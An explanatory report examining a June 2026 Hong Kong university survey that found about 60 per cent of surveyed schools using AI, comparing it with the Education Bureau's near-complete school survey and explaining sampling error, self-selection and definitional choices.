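# How many Hong Kong schools use AI: the June 2026 survey and its 60 per cent figure

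## Hong Kong's schools and what it means for one to use AI

In June 2026 the Education University of Hong Kong, which specialises in training teachers, released a survey of school staff. Cheung's *60% of Hong Kong schools using AI for teaching and admin work*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that about 60 per cent of the surveyed schools were using artificial intelligence (AI). This included about 20 per cent that were actively exploring it for teaching, learning and administrative work, and another 40 per cent that had begun to use it but were still learning how from other schools. The remaining 40 per cent were putting it off.

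How much the 60 per cent figure means depends on which schools it is intended to cover and what a school must do to count as an AI user.

### The schools and who runs them

Hong Kong provides 12 years of free schooling. According to the Hong Kong Yearbook's *Education*, children start primary school at about six and spend six years there, then six in secondary school, which ends with a public examination. Children with more severe or multiple disabilities attend special schools. The Education Bureau's *Student Enrolment Statistics, 2025/26* (2026) lists 591 primary schools, 513 secondary schools and 63 special schools, divided as follows.

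| Type of school | Primary | Secondary | Special |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 33 | 30 | 0 |
| Aided (including two "caput" schools) | 420 | 359 | 62 |
| Direct Subsidy Scheme | 21 | 57 | 0 |
| Private, including international | 117 | 67 | 1 |
| All | 591 | 513 | 63 |

The government runs only the 63 schools in the first row. The great majority are aided schools. The government pays their costs, but religious, charitable or clan organisations run most of them. Schools in the Direct Subsidy Scheme receive a subsidy for each student and may also charge fees, and UNESCO's *Non-State Actors in Education* notes that they have more freedom than aided schools over curriculum, staffing and admissions. "Publicly funded" usually covers all of these schools but not private and international ones, and Hong Kong Talent Engage's *Publicly-funded Schools* (2026) uses the same definition. By that definition,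 982 of the schools in the table, or 84 per cent, are publicly funded.

These totals depend slightly on how schools are counted. Some schools teach at both primary and secondary level and appear in both columns. The Education Bureau's *Blueprint for Digital Education Development in Primary and Secondary Schools*, the government's June 2026 plan for technology in schools, mentions questionnaires to 533 primary and 503 secondary schools, all publicly funded. That makes 1,036, which is 54 more than the table. The bureau included special schools in its survey, and the Blueprint probably counts most of them as both primary and secondary schools. This fits the figures, since its primary count is 59 higher than the table's, its secondary count is 57 higher, and there are 62 aided special schools.

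The Education Bureau is the government department responsible for schools. It enforces the education laws, writes policy, sets and monitors standards and distributes public money, but it does not control schools day to day. Each aided school has a sponsoring body, an organisation approved by the government to set up the school and give it a mission. A list from the Education University of Hong Kong includes the Catholic Diocese of Hong Kong, the Anglican church (Hong Kong Sheng Kung Hui), the charity Po Leung Kuk and the Hong Kong Buddhist Association. According to the Hong Kong Yearbook's *School Management Committees*, 448 sponsoring bodies looked after 1,042 aided schools in 1997–98, and the largest had 112.

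The school's own incorporated management committee sits below the sponsoring body. The Education Bureau (2019), in its guide to the division of responsibilities, explains that the sponsoring body's representatives should hold 60 per cent of the seats, and that the principal, teachers, parents, alumni and independent community members also take part. Under the Education Ordinance, the main law on schools, the committee plans the school's work, manages its money and staff, and may sign contracts. The committee therefore has the authority to write AI into an aided school's annual plan or subscribe to a teaching platform, within the sponsoring body's general directions and the conditions attached to public funding.

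Neighbouring schools with the same public funding can be at very different stages of using AI, because a separate committee makes the decisions at each school. But schools with the same sponsoring body may resemble one another. The Education Bureau reports in the Blueprint that some sponsoring bodies already share digital resources, including dedicated grants, with their affiliated schools. A survey that drew many of its schools from a few well-organised sponsoring bodies could give a misleading picture of the rest.

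### What AI is in a school

Most of the recent interest concerns generative AI, software such as chatbots that produces text, images, sound or code on request. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage convincingly. A teacher can ask one for a reading passage with ten questions at two levels of difficulty and get it within seconds. The passage will be fluent, but some of the answers may be wrong. In the guide for teachers that accompanies the Blueprint, the Education Bureau warns of "hallucinations", meaning output that looks plausible but is false, and of bias that a model picks up from its training data. It tells teachers to check everything before they use it, and never to pass on AI-generated marks or feedback without using their own judgement.

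Schools also use plenty of AI that is not generative. In one of the Blueprint's sample lessons, upper-primary pupils examine the plants on their campus, record leaf shapes and flower colours, and work out their own classification. They then use an image-recognition tool and compare its identification with their evidence. Publicly funded platforms include an adaptive system for secondary mathematics, which adjusts the work to the student. Whether a school with only tools like these counts towards the total depends on the wording of the question. The Education University of Hong Kong's *EdUHK Research Reveals Positive Teacher Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes a study that aimed to examine generative AI, while the Education Bureau's own survey results refer more broadly to "AI tools".

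The Education Bureau distinguishes teaching students about AI, which it calls "AI education", from using AI to teach them, which it calls "AI in education". It places both under digital education. Teaching about AI need not involve using it. In the bureau's framework, the youngest pupils learn to sort, classify and find patterns in "unplugged" activities, away from a screen, while junior secondary students study how a machine learns from data and how skewed data distort the result. Using AI to teach covers both a teacher drafting worksheets with a chatbot and the Primary 4 project in which pupils generate pictures of Hong Kong in the 1960s and 1970s, then check them against museum visits, books and the memories of elderly relatives.

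Schools can also use AI for administrative work, where students may never see it. The bureau notes that some have begun experimenting with generative AI to draft documents and transcribe recorded speech.

A school could have any one of these without the others. Its office might use a chatbot to write letters to parents while no teacher uses AI in class, or its computing teacher might explain neural networks though nobody at the school uses a chatbot. If a questionnaire asks only whether the school "uses AI", the person answering has to decide whether such cases count, and reasonable people could decide differently.

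### What counts as a school that uses AI

Individual use of AI is different from school adoption. Individual use means that a teacher or student uses an AI tool, whether or not the school arranged it. School adoption means that the school as an organisation has taken up AI, for example in its plan, purchases or staff training. Individual use can spread through a school without any decision by the management committee, since a teacher needs only a phone and a free account. A school can also buy a platform that few of its teachers ever open.

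An invented example shows how much the choice of definition can change a result. Suppose three schools each have 50 teachers. At School A, 3 teachers use AI, and the school has no plan for it. At School B, 30 teachers use it, also without a school plan. At School C, 30 teachers use it, and the school has a plan and pays for a platform.

| Rule for counting a school as "using AI" | School A | School B | School C | Share of schools |
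|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one teacher uses AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| At least half the teachers use AI | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| The school has an official plan | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The schools are the same in every row. All three percentages are correct, but they are answers to different questions, and a newspaper could print any of them under the same headline.

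The result also depends on how often teachers must use AI for a school to count. Suppose that 20 of the 30 users at School B use AI every week and the other 10 have tried it once or twice. If at least half the teachers must use it weekly, School B no longer counts, because 20 is less than half of 50. Asking teachers whether they have ever used AI can give a very different figure from asking the same teachers whether they use it every week, and the gap tends to be widest when a technology is new and many people are still trying it.

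A survey can also count people instead of schools. Of the 150 teachers at the three schools, 63 use AI, which is 42 per cent, a figure not in the table. A count of students would give another figure, which might be high at all three schools if students use chatbots at home. The Standard's *Our Hong Kong Foundation calls for AI frameworks in schools* describes a survey in which over 91 per cent of teachers and more than 95 per cent of students used AI. That result neither confirms nor contradicts a figure of 60 per cent of schools, because nearly every teacher in a city could use AI while most of its schools had no plan for it.

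Counting by school gives every school the same weight, whatever its size. Based on 2025/26 enrolment figures, the average special school in Hong Kong has about 150 students and the average secondary school about 680. If 60 per cent of schools use AI, the share of students who attend such a school could be well above or below 60 per cent, depending on whether larger schools are more likely to use it.

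A school's answer also depends on who fills in the form. A principal should know whether there is a plan but may have little idea what teachers do on their own laptops. Teachers know their own habits and perhaps those of a few colleagues. If researchers pick five teachers at random from School A, there is a 72 per cent chance that none of them is among the three who use AI, and if they answer from their own experience, the school will appear to have no AI. At School C, one teacher might describe the platform while another doesn't know the school pays for it. Researchers who collect several answers from each school need a rule for combining them, and the resulting percentage depends partly on that rule.

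### Samples, censuses and missing answers

Researchers who want to describe all of Hong Kong's schools can conduct a census, which tries to cover every school. They can also study a sample of schools and use it to estimate the whole. The Education Bureau's enrolment figures come close to a complete census because the bureau already holds records for public sector schools and used a survey with a 100 per cent response rate to cover private schools and other gaps in its records. Samples are cheaper and quicker, and a good one can be quite accurate, but they are subject to two kinds of error that readers often confuse.

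Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample's result and the true figure for the whole group. If exactly 60 per cent of a city's 1,100 schools use AI by some agreed definition, about 19 out of 20 random samples of 100 schools will give a figure between roughly 51 and 69 per cent. With samples of 400 schools, the range narrows to roughly 56 to 64 per cent. Sampling error is fairly harmless because researchers can calculate its likely size in advance and reduce it by drawing a larger sample.

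The calculation holds only if the schools in the sample are chosen at random. Often schools or their staff decide whether to reply, and the results are biased if those who reply differ from those who do not. This is called self-selection bias. Suppose half of a city's 1,000 schools use AI and researchers invite all 1,000 to take part. Schools that use AI are keener to talk about it, so 40 per cent of them reply (200 schools), compared with 20 per cent of the others (100 schools). The researchers then find that 200 of the 300 schools that replied, or 67 per cent, use AI, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

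Surveying more schools does not remove this bias. With ten times as many schools and the same pattern of response, the result would still be 67 per cent, and the larger number of replies would make it look more trustworthy. A high response rate does help, because a small group of missing schools cannot change the total much, however unusual they are. Without one, researchers can compare the schools that replied with the full list by type, size or district, although schools that match on all of these may still differ in their enthusiasm for AI. The bias could also lower the figure, because schools that are struggling with AI might be the most eager to reply, particularly if they expect the results to influence how the government distributes money and training.

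## The Education University survey and its 60 per cent figure

The Education University of Hong Kong (EdUHK) collected answers from staff at about 163 schools, roughly one in seven in the city. The university has published very little about how those schools came to take part, or how the researchers turned individual teachers' answers into a figure for schools, so it is hard to judge whether 60 per cent is a good estimate for the city's other schools.

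### How the university ran the survey

Kong Siu-cheung, who directs the Artificial Intelligence and Digital Competency Education Centre at the Education University of Hong Kong, led the study. According to the university, the purpose was to examine how serving teachers were using generative AI in teaching and school administration. Kong's team collected the questionnaires in May and June 2026, and the university announced the results on 23 June, six days after the Education Bureau published the Blueprint. The team therefore had under eight weeks to collect and check the answers and work out the results, which left little time to follow up with schools that had not replied.

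The team received 1,892 valid questionnaires, 1,162 about teaching and 730 about administrative work. They came from 82 secondary schools, 65 primary schools, 16 special schools and an unstated number of "other educational institutions". Leaving those institutions aside, the average is nearly 12 questionnaires per school, about seven on teaching and between four and five on administration. The number may have varied widely between schools, since one could have sent in 40 and another only one.

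The number of people who took part is less certain. Many teachers also have administrative duties, and the university does not say whether one person could fill in both questionnaires. If everyone who answered about administration also answered about teaching, only 1,162 people took part. Cheung reported that the researchers surveyed 1,892 people, which is correct only if nobody filled in both.

The researchers also held eight focus groups of about six people each, attended by 46 principals and senior teachers from 41 schools. The university says the discussions produced several case studies of AI in teaching and administration. Focus groups are useful for learning why a school has adopted AI quickly or slowly, but they are a poor basis for percentages because the groups are small, participants hear one another's answers, and researchers often invite people who have experiences to share.

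The Hong Kong Federation of Education Workers, a teachers' association, and more than 20 educational organisations supported the study. The university does not explain how they supported it. They may have only endorsed it, but if they passed the questionnaire to their members and affiliated schools, the sample would lean towards schools in their networks.

The mix of schools, at least, is possible to check against the Education Bureau's enrolment statistics for 2025/26.

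| Type of school | Schools in the survey | Schools in Hong Kong | Share surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary | 82 | 513 | 16% |
| Primary | 65 | 591 | 11% |
| Special | 16 | 63 | 25% |
| All | 163 | 1,167 | 14% |

Primary schools make up half of the city's schools but only 40 per cent of those in the survey. If primary and secondary schools differ a good deal in their use of AI, this would distort the result, though probably not by much. For example, if 70 per cent of secondary schools, 50 per cent of primary schools and 60 per cent of special schools used AI, the survey's mix of schools would give 61 per cent and the city's mix 59 per cent, a difference of less than two points before rounding.

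### Where the 60 per cent comes from

The 60 per cent figure does not appear in the university's English announcement. The only percentage given there is "over 20%", the share of primary and secondary schools that were actively exploring the use of AI in teaching, learning and administrative work. The headline figure adds to this the 40 per cent of schools that, according to Cheung, had begun to use AI but were still learning from other schools. The remaining 40 per cent were delaying. It is unclear whether Kong's team or the newspaper combined the first two groups.

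Adding the two groups together is fair only if schools "actively exploring" AI are also using it. In ordinary English, they might not be. A school that has asked three teachers to compare chatbots is exploring AI, even if no pupils or office staff have used it yet. But if schools that have begun to use AI are "still learning from other schools", the schools they learn from are presumably further ahead, and the exploring schools are the obvious candidates. On this reading, the survey divided schools into leaders, followers and those holding back, and it makes sense to count the first two groups as users.

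The survey's categories mix how much a school uses AI with how it learns to use it. A school that is still learning from its neighbours might use AI more than one working alone. This makes the split into 20 and 40 per cent harder to interpret than the 60 per cent total.

Other news outlets reported the same results differently. The Standard (2026) reported the university's figure, that more than 20 per cent of schools were actively exploring AI, and did not mention 60 per cent. TVB News' headline, *Research finds over 20% of school teachers positive about AI* (2026), replaced schools with teachers and "actively exploring" with "positive about".

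| Account | Main result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Education University of Hong Kong | Over 20% of schools actively exploring AI | 1,892 valid questionnaires from 163 schools and other institutions |
| Cheung | About 60% of surveyed schools using AI | 1,892 people |
| The Standard | More than 20% of schools actively exploring AI | More than 1,890 teachers from 160 schools |
| TVB News | Over 20% of teachers (headline) or surveyed schools (text) positive about AI | Nearly 1,900 questionnaires handed out at 163 schools |

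The university reported that teachers generally had a positive attitude towards generative AI in administrative work. Someone who saw only the TVB headline might conclude almost the opposite, that nearly four in five teachers had doubts about AI. The mistake probably came from shortening "over 20% of schools are actively exploring AI" in a way that turned schools exploring AI into teachers approving of it.

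TVB News also reported that the university "distributed" nearly 1,900 questionnaires, but the university says it collected 1,892 valid ones. If both were true, almost everyone who received a questionnaire completed it properly, which would be remarkable for a survey of busy teachers near the end of the school year. More likely, the reporter mistook the number returned for the number sent out. The university has not said how many people or schools it invited, so nobody outside the team can calculate a response rate.

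The South China Morning Post's headline also left out the word "surveyed". Cheung's first sentence is about 60 per cent of surveyed schools, but the headline is about 60 per cent of Hong Kong schools, which extends the result to about a thousand schools that did not answer.

Cheung's report also gives a figure of 61 per cent, which is easy to confuse with the 60 per cent. It is the share of respondents who "focused on teaching applications" (1,162 of 1,892), while the rest dealt with administrative use. It measures the mix of questionnaires collected, not the share of AI in schools that is for teaching or the share of teachers who use AI. If the team had collected another 432 questionnaires about administration, the figure would have been 50 per cent, with no change in what schools were doing. It is close to 60 only by coincidence and is not evidence for the headline.

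### From staff answers to a share of schools

Individual staff members filled in the questionnaires, but the main result is a percentage of schools. Neither the questionnaire nor a full report appears to be public in English or Chinese, so the question behind the 20/40/40 split and the method used to convert staff answers into percentages of schools remain unknown. Several methods are plausible, and they could give quite different results.

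The simplest way to classify the schools would be to ask one person at each, such as the principal or the head of information technology, whether the school was exploring AI, had begun to use it or was putting it off. The split might have come from the focus groups in this way, since principals and senior teachers are well placed to describe their schools and explain why they are waiting. The percentages would then describe 41 schools instead of 163.

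The team might instead have combined the answers of everyone at a school. Suppose 12 staff reply from one school, and 3 say it is actively exploring AI, 4 say it has begun but is still learning, and 5 say it is delaying. The school would count as delaying if the researchers used the most common answer, as having begun if they ranked the answers from least to most advanced and used the middle one, and as exploring if they used the most advanced answer. Staff at a large school are quite likely to disagree in this way.

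Another possibility is that the percentages are shares of staff, which someone later described as shares of schools. Schools that returned more questionnaires would then count for more. For example, if four out of ten schools use AI, and 20 people reply from each of those four but only 5 from each of the other six, then 80 of the 110 respondents, or 73 per cent, work at a school that uses AI, although only 40 per cent of the schools do. If the schools that don't use AI returned more questionnaires each, the figure would be too low.

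The published percentages are too round to show which method the team used. A split of 33, 65 and 65 among 163 schools gives 20.2, 39.9 and 39.9 per cent. A split of 9, 16 and 16 among the 41 focus-group schools gives 22, 39 and 39 per cent. Both fit "over 20%" followed by two groups of about 40 per cent, and a suitable division of the 1,892 questionnaires would too.

### How far chance could move the figure

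Even a random sample of schools would have had some sampling error. In 19 out of 20 random samples, the result will fall within about 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) of the true share *p*, where *n* is the number of schools sampled.

With a true share of 60 per cent and 163 schools, the part inside the square root is 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 163, or about 0.0015. Its square root is 0.038, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. A random sample of 163 schools would usually produce a figure between about 52 and 68 per cent. The formula assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the whole, but 163 schools are 14 per cent of the city's total. An exact calculation would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

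The margin changes a good deal with the number of schools that the split describes.

| What the split might describe | Number | Margin if the true share is 60% | Margin if the true share is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus-group schools | 41 | 15.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Primary and secondary schools only | 147 | 7.9 points | 6.5 points |
| All surveyed schools | 163 | 7.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Questionnaires, treated as independent | 1,892 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |

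If the split came from the 41 focus-group schools, sampling error would give the 60 per cent figure a range of about 45 to 75 per cent, which is too wide to establish that most schools use AI. The figure of 20 per cent for schools actively exploring it would have a range of about 8 to 32 per cent, a larger error relative to its size.

The 2.2-point margin in the last row is the wrong one to use because it assumes that each questionnaire adds separate information. When 12 people at the same school report whether it uses AI, they are all describing one school, and if they agree, the last 11 answers add almost nothing. The large number of questionnaires helps the researchers learn much more about what is happening inside the schools they reached than about what is happening in the others.

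### The schools that did not take part

These margins are valid only for a random sample, and nothing in the university's account suggests that it drew one. They also leave out self-selection, which can't be measured from the number of replies alone.

The 60 per cent figure corresponds to about 98 of the 163 surveyed schools using AI. Another 1,004 schools in the city did not take part. If none of them used AI, the citywide share would be 8 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 94 per cent. Neither extreme is at all likely, but both are consistent with the survey's numbers. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about how the schools that did not take part compare with those that did.

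A fairly modest difference in schools' willingness to take part could affect the result more than sampling error. Suppose the true share is 45 per cent, meaning that 525 schools in Hong Kong use AI and 642 do not. The survey result would still be 60 per cent if 19 per cent of the schools that use AI took part, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The true share could also be higher than 60 per cent if schools that use AI were less willing to take part. If it were 70 per cent, the result would be 60 per cent if 12 per cent of the schools that use AI took part, compared with 19 per cent of the others.

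The first of these seems somewhat more likely, because a questionnaire about generative AI is easier and more interesting to fill in for people who have used it, though schools that want more help also have a reason to reply. Late repliers often resemble people who never reply, so comparing schools that answered straight away with those that needed reminders would give some idea of the direction of any bias, but the university has not published such a comparison.

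The Education Bureau's *Survey on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Schools (2025/26 school year)* (2025) was better placed to avoid the problem because it invited every publicly funded school to answer over two weeks in late 2025. Until the Education University releases its method, its 60 per cent figure is best understood as a rough description of the schools it reached. The same caution applies to Kong's view, reported in a South China Morning Post photo caption, that the adoption rate is strong by global standards.

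### What staff thought, and why some schools are waiting

The university reports that teachers are generally positive about generative AI in administrative work and expect it to save them time and effort. Although it gives a percentage for schools, it does not say how many teachers held these views, how strongly they held them or how many had tried the software.

The finding about time is an expectation, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. A teacher might save 20 minutes by asking a chatbot to draft a letter to parents, then spend 15 minutes correcting dates and removing invented details. To find out whether AI reduces the workload, researchers would have to record how long the same tasks take with and without it, including the checking. The university reports no such measurement. Still, the expectation shows that teachers' attitudes are probably not the main obstacle to using AI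 in the school office.

Kong's team concluded that teachers need a better understanding of generative AI and of how to combine it with their professional knowledge when they guide students. These are different skills, since a teacher may know how a chatbot works but not when it would help a struggling reader. The university does not explain whether the team tested teachers' understanding or asked them to rate it themselves. Self-ratings might exaggerate or understate the gap, because people who have barely used a technology can be poor judges of how well they understand it.

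The team also found that schools need to give teachers more resources, practical help and training when they introduce tools such as chatbots for administrative work. This fits with the reasons the delaying schools gave, which according to Cheung were a shortage of AI talent, manpower constraints and limited funding. Talent and manpower overlap, but they probably refer to different problems. A school short of talent has nobody who knows how to choose an AI tool, set it up and teach colleagues to use it, whereas a school short of manpower may have such a person who already teaches a full timetable.

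These reasons come from the schools themselves, and it is unclear whether respondents wrote them freely or chose them from a list. If they chose from a list, the survey could have missed other reasons. A principal might be waiting because of worries about students' personal data, because parents object, or because the evidence that AI helps children learn seems thin. If the questionnaire offered only practical obstacles, such a principal might have ticked "limited funding", which is true of nearly every school. All three reported reasons suggest schools that would use AI if they could. Some of the 40 per cent may not want to, at least for now, and more money would do little to change their minds.

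### The training that the university recommends and provides

The university's main recommendation is more thorough training for working teachers, to help them use AI to develop students' "metacognitive abilities". Metacognition usually means thinking about one's own thinking. For example, students use it when they notice that they have not understood a page and reread it. Students using a chatbot might notice that they could not explain the argument of a well-written essay without help.

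The university uses the term more broadly. Its examples include understanding what AI is, thinking critically about how AI can enhance human intelligence, directing one's own learning and thinking creatively. Most researchers would call the first of these knowledge and the last creativity. The university also wants teachers to develop metacognitive abilities for "optimising administrative workflows", a phrase it does not define. It is presumably thinking of a teacher who, when planning a school outing, considers which steps a chatbot can handle, such as drafting the letter to parents, and which need a person, such as checking pupils' medical needs. Afterwards the teacher would ask whether this had saved any time.

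These are sensible things to teach, but a goal this broad is hard to measure. Almost any change in how teachers or students work could be counted as an improvement in metacognition. The university's announcement includes no test of metacognition, so it is unclear how the team judged that teachers lacked it or how anyone would know if training had helped.

May Cheng May-hung, the university's vice president for academic affairs, described a larger change in the profession, with teachers moving from passing on knowledge to designing how students learn. Kong said the university would work with schools and their sponsoring bodies to start training, set up learning communities where teachers help one another, and bring AI into school subjects and administration.

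The university already provides training of this kind. EdUHK scheduled a five-week, full-time AI course for primary school teachers, led by Kong, from 20 April to 26 May 2026. Participants learn to build chatbots for lessons, use Microsoft Copilot for office work and handle privacy and cybersecurity problems. The government funds the course, and schools that release a teacher to attend may hire a substitute. *在職教師專業進修課程*, EdUHK's list of courses for serving teachers, also includes six-day courses on AI literacy for secondary teachers and on AI multimedia tools for primary teaching. Both were due to run from 22 to 29 June, the week the university announced its findings.

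Kong's centre also offered a two-day workshop for 30 science teachers in August 2025, at a fee of HK$5,000, according to EdUHK's *AI for Science Education Funding Programme*. Publicly funded secondary schools could apply for a one-off grant of HK$100,000 from the Quality Education Fund, a public fund for projects in schools, and spend part of it on courses like this. The Education Bureau had invited the centre to develop a course on using generative AI in junior secondary science.

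The university therefore stands to benefit if schools and the government accept that teachers need more training in AI. The finding may still be right, since a university that trains teachers is well placed to study what they need, and its staff may notice gaps that others miss. The university was also open about its interest, announcing its training plans alongside the results. But that interest is a reason to want to see the questionnaire, the response rate and the percentages behind the finding before treating the survey as independent evidence for spending more on such courses.

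The university's interest as a training provider matters less for the 60 per cent figure, because it has more to gain from showing that teachers are unprepared than from showing that schools already use AI. A lower adoption rate would have suited it at least as well. How the team found its respondents is a more practical concern. Teachers need their principal's recommendation to join the university's AI courses, so the schools that send them probably already have some interest in AI. If Kong's team invited schools through contacts from these courses, it would have reached more enthusiastic schools and fewer reluctant ones.

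Training would also solve only part of the problem the delaying schools described. It could give a school a teacher who understands AI, and the government's arrangement for substitutes helps with lessons while that teacher is away. But after the course, the teacher still needs time to help colleagues, and the school still has to pay for whatever software it chooses.

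## The Education Bureau's survey of nearly every publicly funded school

About six months before the Education University announced its results, the Education Bureau asked every publicly funded school in Hong Kong about AI. Almost all of them replied, so self-selection can't have affected the bureau's figures much. The main doubts are whether schools knew how many of their teachers used AI and whether they had reasons to exaggerate.

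### How the bureau ran the survey

On 28 November 2025 the Education Bureau sent a circular to the heads of all government, aided, caput and Direct Subsidy Scheme schools, including special schools. The bureau gave them until 12 December to fill in a questionnaire through its online messaging system. It said it wanted schools' views and other information to help it design support for digital education. The circular did not include the questionnaire, and the bureau does not appear to have published it since.

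The Education Bureau summarised the results in an annex to the Blueprint. It had sent questionnaires to 533 primary and 503 secondary schools and received 1,011 replies, a response rate of 97.6 per cent. The margin of error for a random sample does not apply, because the bureau tried to reach every school in the group it was studying. But that group leaves out private and international schools, which make up about 16 per cent of the city's schools.

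### What the schools reported

The bureau gave exact percentages for only one question. In 54.2 per cent of primary schools and 70.2 per cent of secondary schools, at least half the teachers had started using AI tools to assist learning and teaching. The bureau gave the other results in approximate terms, such as "about 40%" or "more than half". The right-hand column below averages the primary and secondary figures, weighted by the number of schools at each level, except where the bureau gave only a single figure.

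| Result | Primary | Secondary | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI already in the school's plan | About 40% | About 50% | About 45% |
| AI to enter the plan within one or two school years | Over 40% | Over 30% | Over 35% |
| All teaching staff had taken part in AI training | Not given | Not given | Close to 50% |
| School had a working group on AI in teaching | Not given | Not given | Over 50% |
| At least half the teachers had started using AI | 54.2% | 70.2% | About 62% |
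| School had used Quality Education Fund money or resources for AI in teaching | Over 60% | Over 80% | About 70% or more |

More schools had at least half their teachers using AI than had AI in their plans. At least about 14 per cent of primary schools and about 20 per cent of secondary schools had this level of use but no mention of AI in the plan. These minimums assume that every school with AI in its plan also had at least half its teachers using it. The true shares are probably higher, since some schools are likely to have put AI in their plans before many teachers took it up.

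About 80 per cent of schools at each level either had AI in their plans or expected to add it within two school years. Vice-principals led more than 60 per cent of the working groups, so at least 30 per cent of all schools had a vice-principal coordinating the use of AI in teaching.

The bureau also reported that teachers of languages, mathematics, science and technology, humanities, arts and physical education had begun to use AI. They used it to prepare materials, plan teaching strategies, write test questions, mark work and give feedback. The bureau gave no percentages for these subjects, so AI use in any one of them could have been limited to a few teachers.

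Schools most wanted training in preparing materials, teaching students of differing abilities, planning teaching strategies, and marking and feedback. Teachers were already using AI for all of these except teaching students of differing abilities. Many had evidently started before they felt well prepared, even though at nearly half the schools all the teaching staff had had some AI training.

Earlier schemes partly explain the high figure for the Quality Education Fund. The Education Bureau's *Latest Progress of Promoting Digital Education in Schools* (2025) reported that more than 220 publicly funded schools had joined a pilot of AI in junior secondary science, which the fund paid for. That is equivalent to about 44 per cent of the secondary schools in the survey. Primary schools could not join, which probably explains part of the difference between the two levels.

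### Combining primary and secondary schools

The bureau did not publish an overall figure for schools where at least half the teachers used AI, but the two percentages and the number of schools at each level are enough to calculate one:

(533 × 54.2% + 503 × 70.2%) ÷ 1,036 = 642 ÷ 1,036 ≈ 62%

The calculation assumes that primary and secondary schools were about equally likely to reply, but the response rate was so high that this hardly matters. The share among schools that replied would be 62.2 per cent if all 25 missing schools were primary schools, and 61.8 per cent if all were secondary schools. The missing schools' answers could not have changed the result much either. The overall share would be about 60 per cent if none of them had passed the test, and about 63 per cent if all of them had. For the Education University survey, the corresponding range was 8 to 94 per cent.

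The bureau's totals probably count about 54 special schools twice, which adds slightly more uncertainty. The share of individual schools that passed the test would be about 60 per cent if all of these special schools passed, and about 65 per cent if none did.

The bureau's figure of 62 per cent is close to the 60 per cent reported from the Education University survey, but the bureau's test was much stricter, since a school where 20 of 50 teachers used AI would fail it. The share of schools with any AI use must therefore be at least 62 per cent, and was probably much higher. Even if each teacher had only a one in 20 chance of using AI, independently of the others, about 92 per cent of schools with 50 teachers would have at least one user. Teachers influence one another, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but a school of that size with no users would still be unusual.

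The question about public funds gives a higher minimum for the share of schools that had adopted AI. About 70 per cent or more of schools had used the Quality Education Fund to bring AI into their teaching, so they had adopted it in at least a modest way. These answers imply that at most about 30 per cent of publicly funded schools had no AI in their teaching at the end of 2025.

### The 40 per cent said to be delaying

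In June 2026, Cheung reported that 40 per cent of the schools in the Education University survey were delaying the use of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's results if "delaying" means that nobody at the school used it. The share of schools without AI would have had to rise from at most 30 per cent to 40 per cent in six months, while schools were getting more money and encouragement to use it.

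Differences between the samples probably don't explain this. Secondary schools, which use AI more, made up a larger share of the Education University's sample than of the city's schools, so AI should have looked slightly more common in the university's results. Applying the bureau's two percentages to the university's 82 secondary and 65 primary schools, and leaving out special schools, gives 63 per cent.

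The university's sample may also have included private schools, but these would explain the gap only if they were far less likely to have AI than publicly funded schools. If the sample matched the city's mix of public and private schools, and 30 per cent of the publicly funded schools had no AI, about 93 per cent of the private schools would also have to be without it for the overall share to reach 40 per cent.

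Chance could more plausibly explain the 40 per cent figure, depending on how many schools it describes. If 30 per cent of all schools had no AI, 19 out of 20 random samples of 163 schools would give a figure between about 23 and 37 per cent. For a random sample of 41, the number of schools in the university's focus groups, the range would be about 16 to 44 per cent, which includes 40. Self-selection could also have raised the figure, but only if schools without AI were keener than others to answer questions about it.

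The Education University of Hong Kong's survey covered generative AI, so a school whose only AI was an adaptive mathematics platform might have counted as a user in the bureau's survey but not in the university's. There were probably few such schools, since preparing materials and writing test questions are among the most common uses of a chatbot.

Counting lessons about AI would have changed the university's results even more, leaving hardly any secondary schools classed as delaying. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ12*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2025, almost all publicly funded schools had introduced the bureau's enriched coding lessons in upper primary or its AI lessons in junior secondary.

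The most likely explanation is that people answering the university's questions were thinking about adoption by schools. At the end of 2025, about 55 per cent of publicly funded schools did not have AI in their plans, including over 35 per cent that expected to add it within two school years. A principal at one of these schools could reasonably have said that the school was delaying, even if most of its teachers already used chatbots to prepare lessons. The delaying schools also reported shortages of talent, staff and money, which fits this explanation because such shortages would limit a school's plans more than a teacher's own use of a free chatbot.

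If this is right, many of the 40 per cent were schools where individual teachers used AI but the school had not yet organised its use. Few can have rejected AI altogether. The Education Bureau's *Replies to supplementary questions raised by Legislative Council Members*, written after a budget meeting in April 2026, reported that every eligible publicly funded school had applied for the bureau's HK$500,000 AI grant and been approved. A school could have secured this money and still been "delaying" in June because it had not decided what to buy.

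The similarity between 60 and 62 per cent is therefore probably a coincidence. The Education University's figure seems closer to a count of schools that have begun to organise their use of AI, while the bureau's counts schools where use is common among teachers. This can't be confirmed without the university's questionnaire.

### How accurate the schools' answers were

The high response rate does not guarantee that the answers are accurate. The bureau appears to have collected one reply per school, or one per section for schools that teach at both levels, as it did for its *Survey on Information Technology in Education for the 2023/24 School Year* (2024). On the 2023/24 form, schools also had to state whether the principal had endorsed the answers. Whoever filled in the AI questionnaire had to estimate how many colleagues used AI. The phrase "started using" AI could also cover a teacher who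 had tried a chatbot once.

However, schools may have underestimated how many of their teachers used AI. RTHK's *Think tank calls for AI frameworks in schools* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of teachers used AI in a survey by the think tank Our Hong Kong Foundation. The participants in that survey came mostly from secondary schools. The bureau's results are hard to reconcile with a figure that high. If schools had equal numbers of teachers, at most about 85 per cent of secondary teachers would be using AI, even with every teacher using it in the 70.2 per cent of secondary schools that passed the test and just under half using it in the others.

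If school heads did not know about their teachers' private use of AI, that would explain the difference. But the think tank also counted AI use for administrative work, and its participants may have been unusually interested in AI.

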